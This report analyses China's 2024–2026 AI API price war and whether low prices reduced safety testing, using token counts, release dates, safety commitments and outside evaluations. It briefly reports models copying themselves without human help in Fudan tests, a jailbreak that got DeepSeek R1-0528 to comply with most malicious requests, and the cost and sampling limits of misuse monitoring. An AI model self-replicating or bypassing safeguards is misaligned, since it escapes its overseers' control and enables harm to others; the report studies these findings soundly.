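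Investors in the newly listed Zhipu and MiniMax also wanted revenue, but that pressure can lead a company either to raise prices or to cut them. Zhipu said that its first-quarter API revenue was sixty times that of a year earlier, according to The Business Times, so its price rises evidently did not drive away many customers. MiniMax, which had similar shareholders, halved the price of its new models. Halving a price can also increase revenue if use more than doubles as a result.

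### The search for official pressure

No publicly known order or guidance from SAMR, the NDRC or MIIT told developers to raise API prices or stop cutting them. The closest is SAMR's summons of February 2026, which did not mention AI. If that meeting had pushed prices up, the companies that attended should have led the rise. Instead, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance launched discounts or cheaper models in June, while Zhipu, which SAMR had not summoned, raised its prices three times.

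State-owned companies, which officials can instruct most easily, were selling tokens very cheaply. 人民日报海外版 (2026), the overseas edition of the People's Daily, described their offers in May. China Telecom sold households 10 million tokens for 9.9 yuan a month (0.99 yuan per million) or 80 million for 49.9 yuan (0.62 yuan per million). China Unicom's Shanghai branch offered one-person companies renewals from 1 yuan per million. These prices were less than a tenth of CAICT's average, though they are not directly comparable with it because the plans may rely on inexpensive models.

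Local government also helped buyers. In a 2026 notice, Shanghai's economic and information technology commission offered "token vouchers" to companies that pay to use other companies' models (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). A voucher reduces the buyer's cost without requiring the developer to charge less. When computing power is scarce, the extra demand may even raise list prices slightly, although that is not the purpose.

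Officials and researchers close to the ministry talked mainly about how to measure tokens. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration and sits on the NDRC's leadership group, called tokens a yardstick for metering, pricing and settling payments for AI services, as 邢 (2026) reports. Wang of CAICT argued that a low price can reflect engineering skill and a high one can reflect waste, and he wanted common standards and clear bills so that customers could tell the difference. He expected tokens to become cheaper and better over time and did not ask developers to charge more.

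MIIT spoke differently to battery makers. At a meeting on 7 January 2026, it and three other departments told makers of vehicle and energy-storage batteries that low-price competition was disrupting the market and had to be brought under control, according to China Electronics News (2026). Officials may have made the same complaint to AI developers in private, but if so, it had little effect on DeepSeek and Xiaomi, whose cuts that May were among the largest since the price war began.

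## What the price war shows about deployment pressure and safety

Deployment pressure from low prices can widen the use of existing models, speed up the release of new ones, and reduce testing before release. Each effect can happen without the others. For example, a company might serve ten times as many customers with a model that it tested thoroughly a year earlier. There is good evidence that use grew after May 2024, little evidence that releases sped up, and almost no direct evidence about testing.

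### Wider use

China's National Data Administration has published several counts of the tokens that models in the country process each day. CAICT, the MIIT research institute that also tracks model prices, supplied the latest count.

| Date | Tokens per day | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| early 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
| start of 2025 | just over 1 trillion | officials at the Digital China Summit |
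| end of June 2025 | more than 30 trillion | National Data Administration |
| end of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | more than 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | about 500 trillion | CAICT |

Xinhua gives the administration's figures for early 2024, the end of 2025 and March 2026. TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) gives the mid-2025 figure, and an article republished by the Fujian government (2026) gives the figure for the start of 2025.

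CAICT's counts do not fit well with the data administration's. According to 凤凰网科技, CAICT's June figure is nearly four times its figure for December 2025. CAICT must therefore have counted a little over 125 trillion tokens a day that December, at least a quarter more than the data administration did. A comparison of the administration's March figure with CAICT's June figure shows use more than tripling in three months, after growing by 40 percent in the previous three. Part of that jump probably comes from different ways of counting. In November 2026, a World Internet Conference publication still used the March figure, CNR reported.

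The early counts are doubtful too. Tan Dai of Volcano Engine said that ByteDance's Doubao models alone were handling 4 trillion tokens a day in December 2024. That is several times the figure officials later gave for the whole country as of a few weeks after that. Still, the growth is much too large for such discrepancies to explain.

Some business users say high prices discouraged them from using AI. Yang Gongyifan, who chairs a chip company in Hangzhou, told Xinhua that engineers used to avoid AI because of its cost and now cannot do without it. The claim is plausible because a company that pays for every token will try fewer uses when tokens are expensive, though a chip company has an interest in making it.

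The timing suggests that other causes mattered more than the price cuts. Use grew roughly tenfold between early 2024 and the start of 2025, a period that includes the price war, and almost a hundredfold during 2025. Customers need time to build products on a cheap model, so some of the later growth may be a delayed effect of the cuts. But DeepSeek also released R1 in January 2025 and popularized reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In the first half of 2026, use nearly quadrupled even though average prices had risen.

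According to Chen (2026), in *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿*, Liu Liehong, the head of the data administration, attributed the growth in token use to deeper applications and the move from chatbots to agents that make decisions and carry out tasks. Agents also make token counts a poor measure of how many people use AI. If the fivefold growth in the length of an average exchange had all come in the first half of 2026, a fourfold rise in tokens would have meant a fifth fewer exchanges.

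Most of the tokens in the official counts were probably never sold at an API price. China used about 21.1 quadrillion tokens in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) expected cloud companies to process about 2 quadrillion tokens for outside customers that year, less than a tenth of the total. CAICT's figure excludes the cloud companies' own products, such as free chatbots, and would also exclude models that customers run on their own machines. Cutting API prices doesn't directly affect either. Sales to outside customers still grew quickly, to more than 17 times the 114 trillion tokens that the market research firm IDC counted for 2024.

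According to CAICT, text processing, role play, assistants, search, coding and marketing account for more than half of these customers' use of the models. Banks, government offices and hospitals have stricter requirements for data security and increasingly want models installed on their own systems. Developers did not cut the price of that service in May 2024, so the cuts probably did most to spread AI in fields where a wrong answer does limited damage. Coding is a partial exception, because a model that writes software can also help someone attack software.

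The state adds to the pressure for wider use. According to Xinhua, the data administration said in July 2026 that it was promoting AI in industry, medicine and finance to get companies to adopt it on a large scale, and it encouraged business models built on tokens. Mao Shengyong, deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics, had already presented the figure of 140 trillion tokens a day as a sign of progress, according to TechNode's *China authority says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March* (2026). Officials who see token use as progress have little reason to object when low prices increase it.

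### Faster releases

The best-known claim that the price war would speed up development comes from the June 2024 conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In an account of the event, Cheng attributes this view to leading executives, but none of the four quoted at length on the price war makes this claim.

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, said that cheap models would become infrastructure like water and electricity, which would give developers more room to grow. Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan expected models to spread quickly and many companies to stop training their own. Li Dahai, who runs the start-up ModelBest, thought that the price war was partly marketing but that lower prices were healthy. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said that competition would eventually depend on profitability, and that developers could avoid price wars once AI did more of the work in a business than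 people did. He estimated that AI's share of that work was then perhaps 1 percent. Zhang's remark comes closest to predicting faster development, but it concerns the growth of companies rather than their release dates.

Release dates are better evidence. The table lists the main model versions from three developers in the price war. Alibaba's Qwen2 is on the left because it came out only about two weeks after the company's price cut, too soon for the cut to have influenced its development.

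| Company | Up to early June 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen (August 2023), Qwen1.5 (February 2024), Qwen2 (June 2024) | Qwen2.5 (September 2024), Qwen3 (April 2025) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek 67B (late November 2023), V2 (early May 2024) | V3 (late December 2024) |
| Zhipu | ChatGLM2 (June 2023), ChatGLM3 (October 2023), GLM-4 (January 2024) | GLM-4-Plus (August 2024), GLM-4.5 (July 2025) |

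Before the price war, Alibaba released new versions of Qwen six and then four months apart. Afterward, it took a little over three months to release Qwen2.5 and seven more to release Qwen3, so the average interval stayed at about five months. DeepSeek's interval grew from five months to almost eight. Zhipu had released a new version every three or four months, but then took seven months for GLM-4-Plus and eleven for GLM-4.5.

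These intervals do not show that releases generally sped up in the year after May 2024. The comparison is rough because companies decide what to call a new version. It also leaves out smaller updates and DeepSeek's R1, which followed V3 by less than a month. Later models were also larger and harder to train, so developers might have slowed down even more without the price war.

Releases did become very frequent later. By August 2026, developers were updating their flagship models almost every month, according to people in the industry cited by Securities Times. The newspaper described a worldwide contest that had moved from raw intelligence to agents and the products around them. The Chinese price cuts of 2024 can explain little of this change, because it also took place among American developers, who faced different prices and regulators.

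Publicity can also influence release dates. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A company that wants attention at the year's largest industry event has a deadline regardless of its rivals' prices.

CAICT found in January 2026 that the number of companies regularly releasing new base models had fallen considerably. Graylin and colleagues saw the same change at the Shanghai conference, where exhibitors showed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later. The price war may have persuaded some companies to give up, as Wang predicted, but the rising cost of training would have done so too. The monthly updates suggest that development remained fast even with fewer companies competing.

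The clearest case of hurried deployment came in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 became famous and cloud companies rushed to offer it. CAICT monitored 11 platforms and found that 13 percent of calls to the model failed in February. By September fewer than 1 percent did. Many platforms had evidently put R1 on sale before they could run it reliably. They rushed because customers suddenly wanted it, and they would probably have done the same without the previous year's price cuts. Failed calls measure reliability rather than safety, but a company that skips reliability checks may also skip safety checks.

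### Reviews, staff and commitments

The only official figures on testing that cover 2024 are the counts of services that completed the CAC's launch review. These counts do not show how long developers tested their models or how many they held back, and they cannot separate the effect of prices from other factors.

Developers have published little about the people and money they devote to safety. Most of what is known concerns ByteDance and dates from 2026. In August the company reportedly created a department for AI data and safety on the same level as its main business units (TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026)). In October its AI research unit, Seed, set up a team called Alignment & Preparedness and began recruiting 10 researchers worldwide (AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026)). "Alignment"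 means making a model behave as people intend. The team is also meant to keep models from being used for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Caixin.

Seed was the first leading Chinese laboratory to create a department for advanced AI risks, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). If so, none of the companies in the 2024 price war had a dedicated team of this kind when they cut their prices, though they may have had people doing the same work in other departments. The price war then cannot have led them to close such teams, but it may have delayed their creation. It is hard to tell whether low prices encouraged or discouraged ByteDance's decision, because the company had kept its API prices low and was subsidising a free app, while agents had made officials and customers more worried about safety by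 October 2026.

On 21 May 2024, the day Alibaba and Baidu cut their prices, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu, which had cut the price of its entry-level model less than two weeks earlier, was the only company from mainland China among the 16 original signatories. The signatories promised to define the level of risk at which they would stop developing or deploying a model, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

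AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article from October 2025, finds that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments. It also calls compliance patchy worldwide. Companies outside the Chinese price war broke the same promises, so the failure can be explained without the commercial pressure on companies like Zhipu, which earned little on each API sale.

In December 2024 an industry alliance published a separate set of commitments that CAICT had drafted. Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), and CAICT counted 22 signatories by January 2026. In July 2025, 18 companies described their work on risk management, transparency, research on severe risks, and the security of models, data and infrastructure. The companies chose what to disclose, so the descriptions are weak evidence of how much they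 tested. Thirteen companies later signed similar commitments on agents (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*).

All of this followed the price war, but other events can explain it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how China began to discuss catastrophic AI risks more concretely while investing heavily in development and deployment. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched an association presented as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Regardless of its prices, a company that wanted good relations with officials had more reason to sign a safety commitment in 2025 than in early 2024.

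### Evaluations of Chinese models

Tests by outsiders can reveal whether a finished model is dangerous or easy to misuse, but they reveal less about how its developer prepared it. A developer may test a model thoroughly and still release it with a known weakness, or test very little and release a safe one by luck.

In 2025 the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the newsletter Import AI, the results were similar for both groups. Models had begun to pose some risk of helping with chemical or biological weapons, and those that reason at length were more capable but less safe. A gap between the groups would have been likely if the price war had made Chinese developers much more careless than others. But American developers had also been cutting prices, so the assessment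 did not compare companies under price pressure with companies free of it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reached a much less favourable result in September 2025. When its researchers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The Shanghai study mainly tested dangerous abilities and the American one resistance to misuse, which may explain much of the difference. Each tester also had a stake in the outcome, since the Shanghai laboratory develops models itself and the US government regards DeepSeek as a rival.

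Researchers at Fudan University tested whether 32 Chinese and foreign models could copy themselves without human help. Eleven could, according to CAICT's report. This total alone is not enough to judge the price war, because the ability depends mainly on a model's general skill with computers.

CAICT has built a set of more than 15,000 test cases for coding models, covering nine programming languages and 13 methods of attack. A state-affiliated think tank, possibly CAICT itself, found that most of the coding models it evaluated had insufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Hurried testing could explain this weakness, but so could a developer's belief that customers dislike models that refuse requests.

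Concordia AI reported that CAICT added severe risks to its general safety benchmark in February 2026. That year CAICT also invited companies to register their models for assessment in June and July, and planned to publish the results and issue certificates afterward (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026)). Companies that expect to do well are more likely to register, so the published results may make the industry look safer than it is.

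Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks risks over time, which is closer to what a study of price pressure would need. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed an important threshold. Chinese developers both cut and raised prices in those months. Commercial pressure is one possible reason for the rise, but it may also have come from the more capable models developers released or from the new version of the platform that Concordia AI launched in July.

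*Red Lines*, an American think tank's study from June 2026, identifies at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models and calls their systems "a serious and growing threat" (*Red Lines*, 2026) to US national security. The study focuses on what the models can do and who can obtain them, so a well-tested model could pose the same threat.

An evaluation could isolate the effect of price pressure only by comparing the same developer's testing before and after the cuts, or by comparing developers with different margins at the same time. None of these studies did either. Published margins allow a very rough version of the second comparison. DeepSeek reportedly kept more than 80 percent of its API revenue as gross profit, while Zhipu kept less than a quarter. If thin margins were the main cause of weak safety work, DeepSeek should have done better than Zhipu.

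The little evidence available points the other way. DeepSeek performed badly in the American test and, according to AI Frontiers, was absent from the second round of Chinese commitments in July 2025. It also needed customers' money less than most developers, since Graylin and colleagues describe it as partly state-owned by 2026, with investors who expect the state to support it. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but did not fulfil them, and in September 2026 it released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Concordia AI. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before everyone has the model. Two companies are far too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that margins decide how careful a developer is.

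Outsiders may find such comparisons harder in future. Developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's analysis of the 2026 AI Index. The average covers major developers in general, so the decline reflects more than conditions in China.

### Thin margins and cheap tests

Low prices could harm safety because a company that has lost revenue may be tempted to cut testing, which costs money and earns nothing directly.

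Several Chinese developers made a similar argument about chips at the Shanghai conference. They told Graylin and colleagues that laboratories with scarce resources are more likely to cut corners, and that US export controls therefore make AI less safe. The argument serves their interest in getting more chips, but it is also a rare admission that developers test less when resources run short. A shortage of money could have the same effect. Graylin also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules rather than as a research priority. If so, developers would cut voluntary tests before those that regulators require.

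But lost API revenue was probably not the deciding factor in 2024. At Doubao Pro's input price, ByteDance's token use in mid-May 2024 was worth only about 35 million yuan a year, and the company could have paid for a large safety team with money from its other businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax had investors' money for research, and their managers decided how much of it went to safety. The price war could have influenced those decisions by making managers more anxious about rivals, but that would not appear in company accounts or price lists.

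Lower inference prices also make some safety tests cheaper. CAICT's general safety benchmark contains more than a million test items. If each item used 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, an outside tester who ran a million of them on Qwen-Long would have paid 40,000 yuan on 20 May 2024 and 2,500 yuan a day later. CAICT also has more than 80 attack templates. Applying 80 of them to every item would have cost 3.2 million yuan at the old price, which few university groups could afford, and 200,000 yuan at the new one.

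Developers benefit less from a price cut, because they run tests at their own cost. If Alibaba's costs did not change when it cut prices on 21 May, its cost of testing Qwen-Long did not change either. Efficiency gains do help developers. DeepSeek-V2 could generate text almost six times as fast as its predecessor on the same hardware, so its engineers could have run the same tests in about a sixth of the time, or about six times as many tests, but it is unknown whether they did either.

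Agents have since made testing expensive again. If a test of an agent uses 50,000 tokens, a million tests at CAICT's average price for 2026 cost about 670,000 yuan, more than 250 times the price of the simple questions on Qwen-Long. Testing also requires paying people to design the tests and judge the results, and cheaper tokens do not reduce that cost. For the most serious risks, these people have to be specialists in fields such as biology or computer security.

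Low prices also cannot give testers the access they need. Graylin and colleagues explain that a thorough evaluation requires more than sending questions through a public API. Evaluators may need intermediate versions of a model, data on its internal activity and access to the systems that run it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills for such work, but there is little public sign that it can demand access to a company's model before release or that its findings affect the CAC's decisions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the same problem in China and the United States, where authority often rests with officials who lack testing skills rather than with the people who know most about testing.

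After release, a developer can use a second model to monitor for misuse. This monitoring gets cheaper as inference does, but the amount of text to check grows with use. When token use quadruples, as it nearly did in the first half of 2026, the cost of checking each token has to fall by three quarters to keep the bill the same. A developer can save money by checking only a sample, but this risks missing rare but serious cases.

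Developers lose even this option when they publish a model's weights, because they cannot see what other people do with their copies. Each company that resold Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026 had to decide for itself whether to pay for monitoring, while competing with the others on price.
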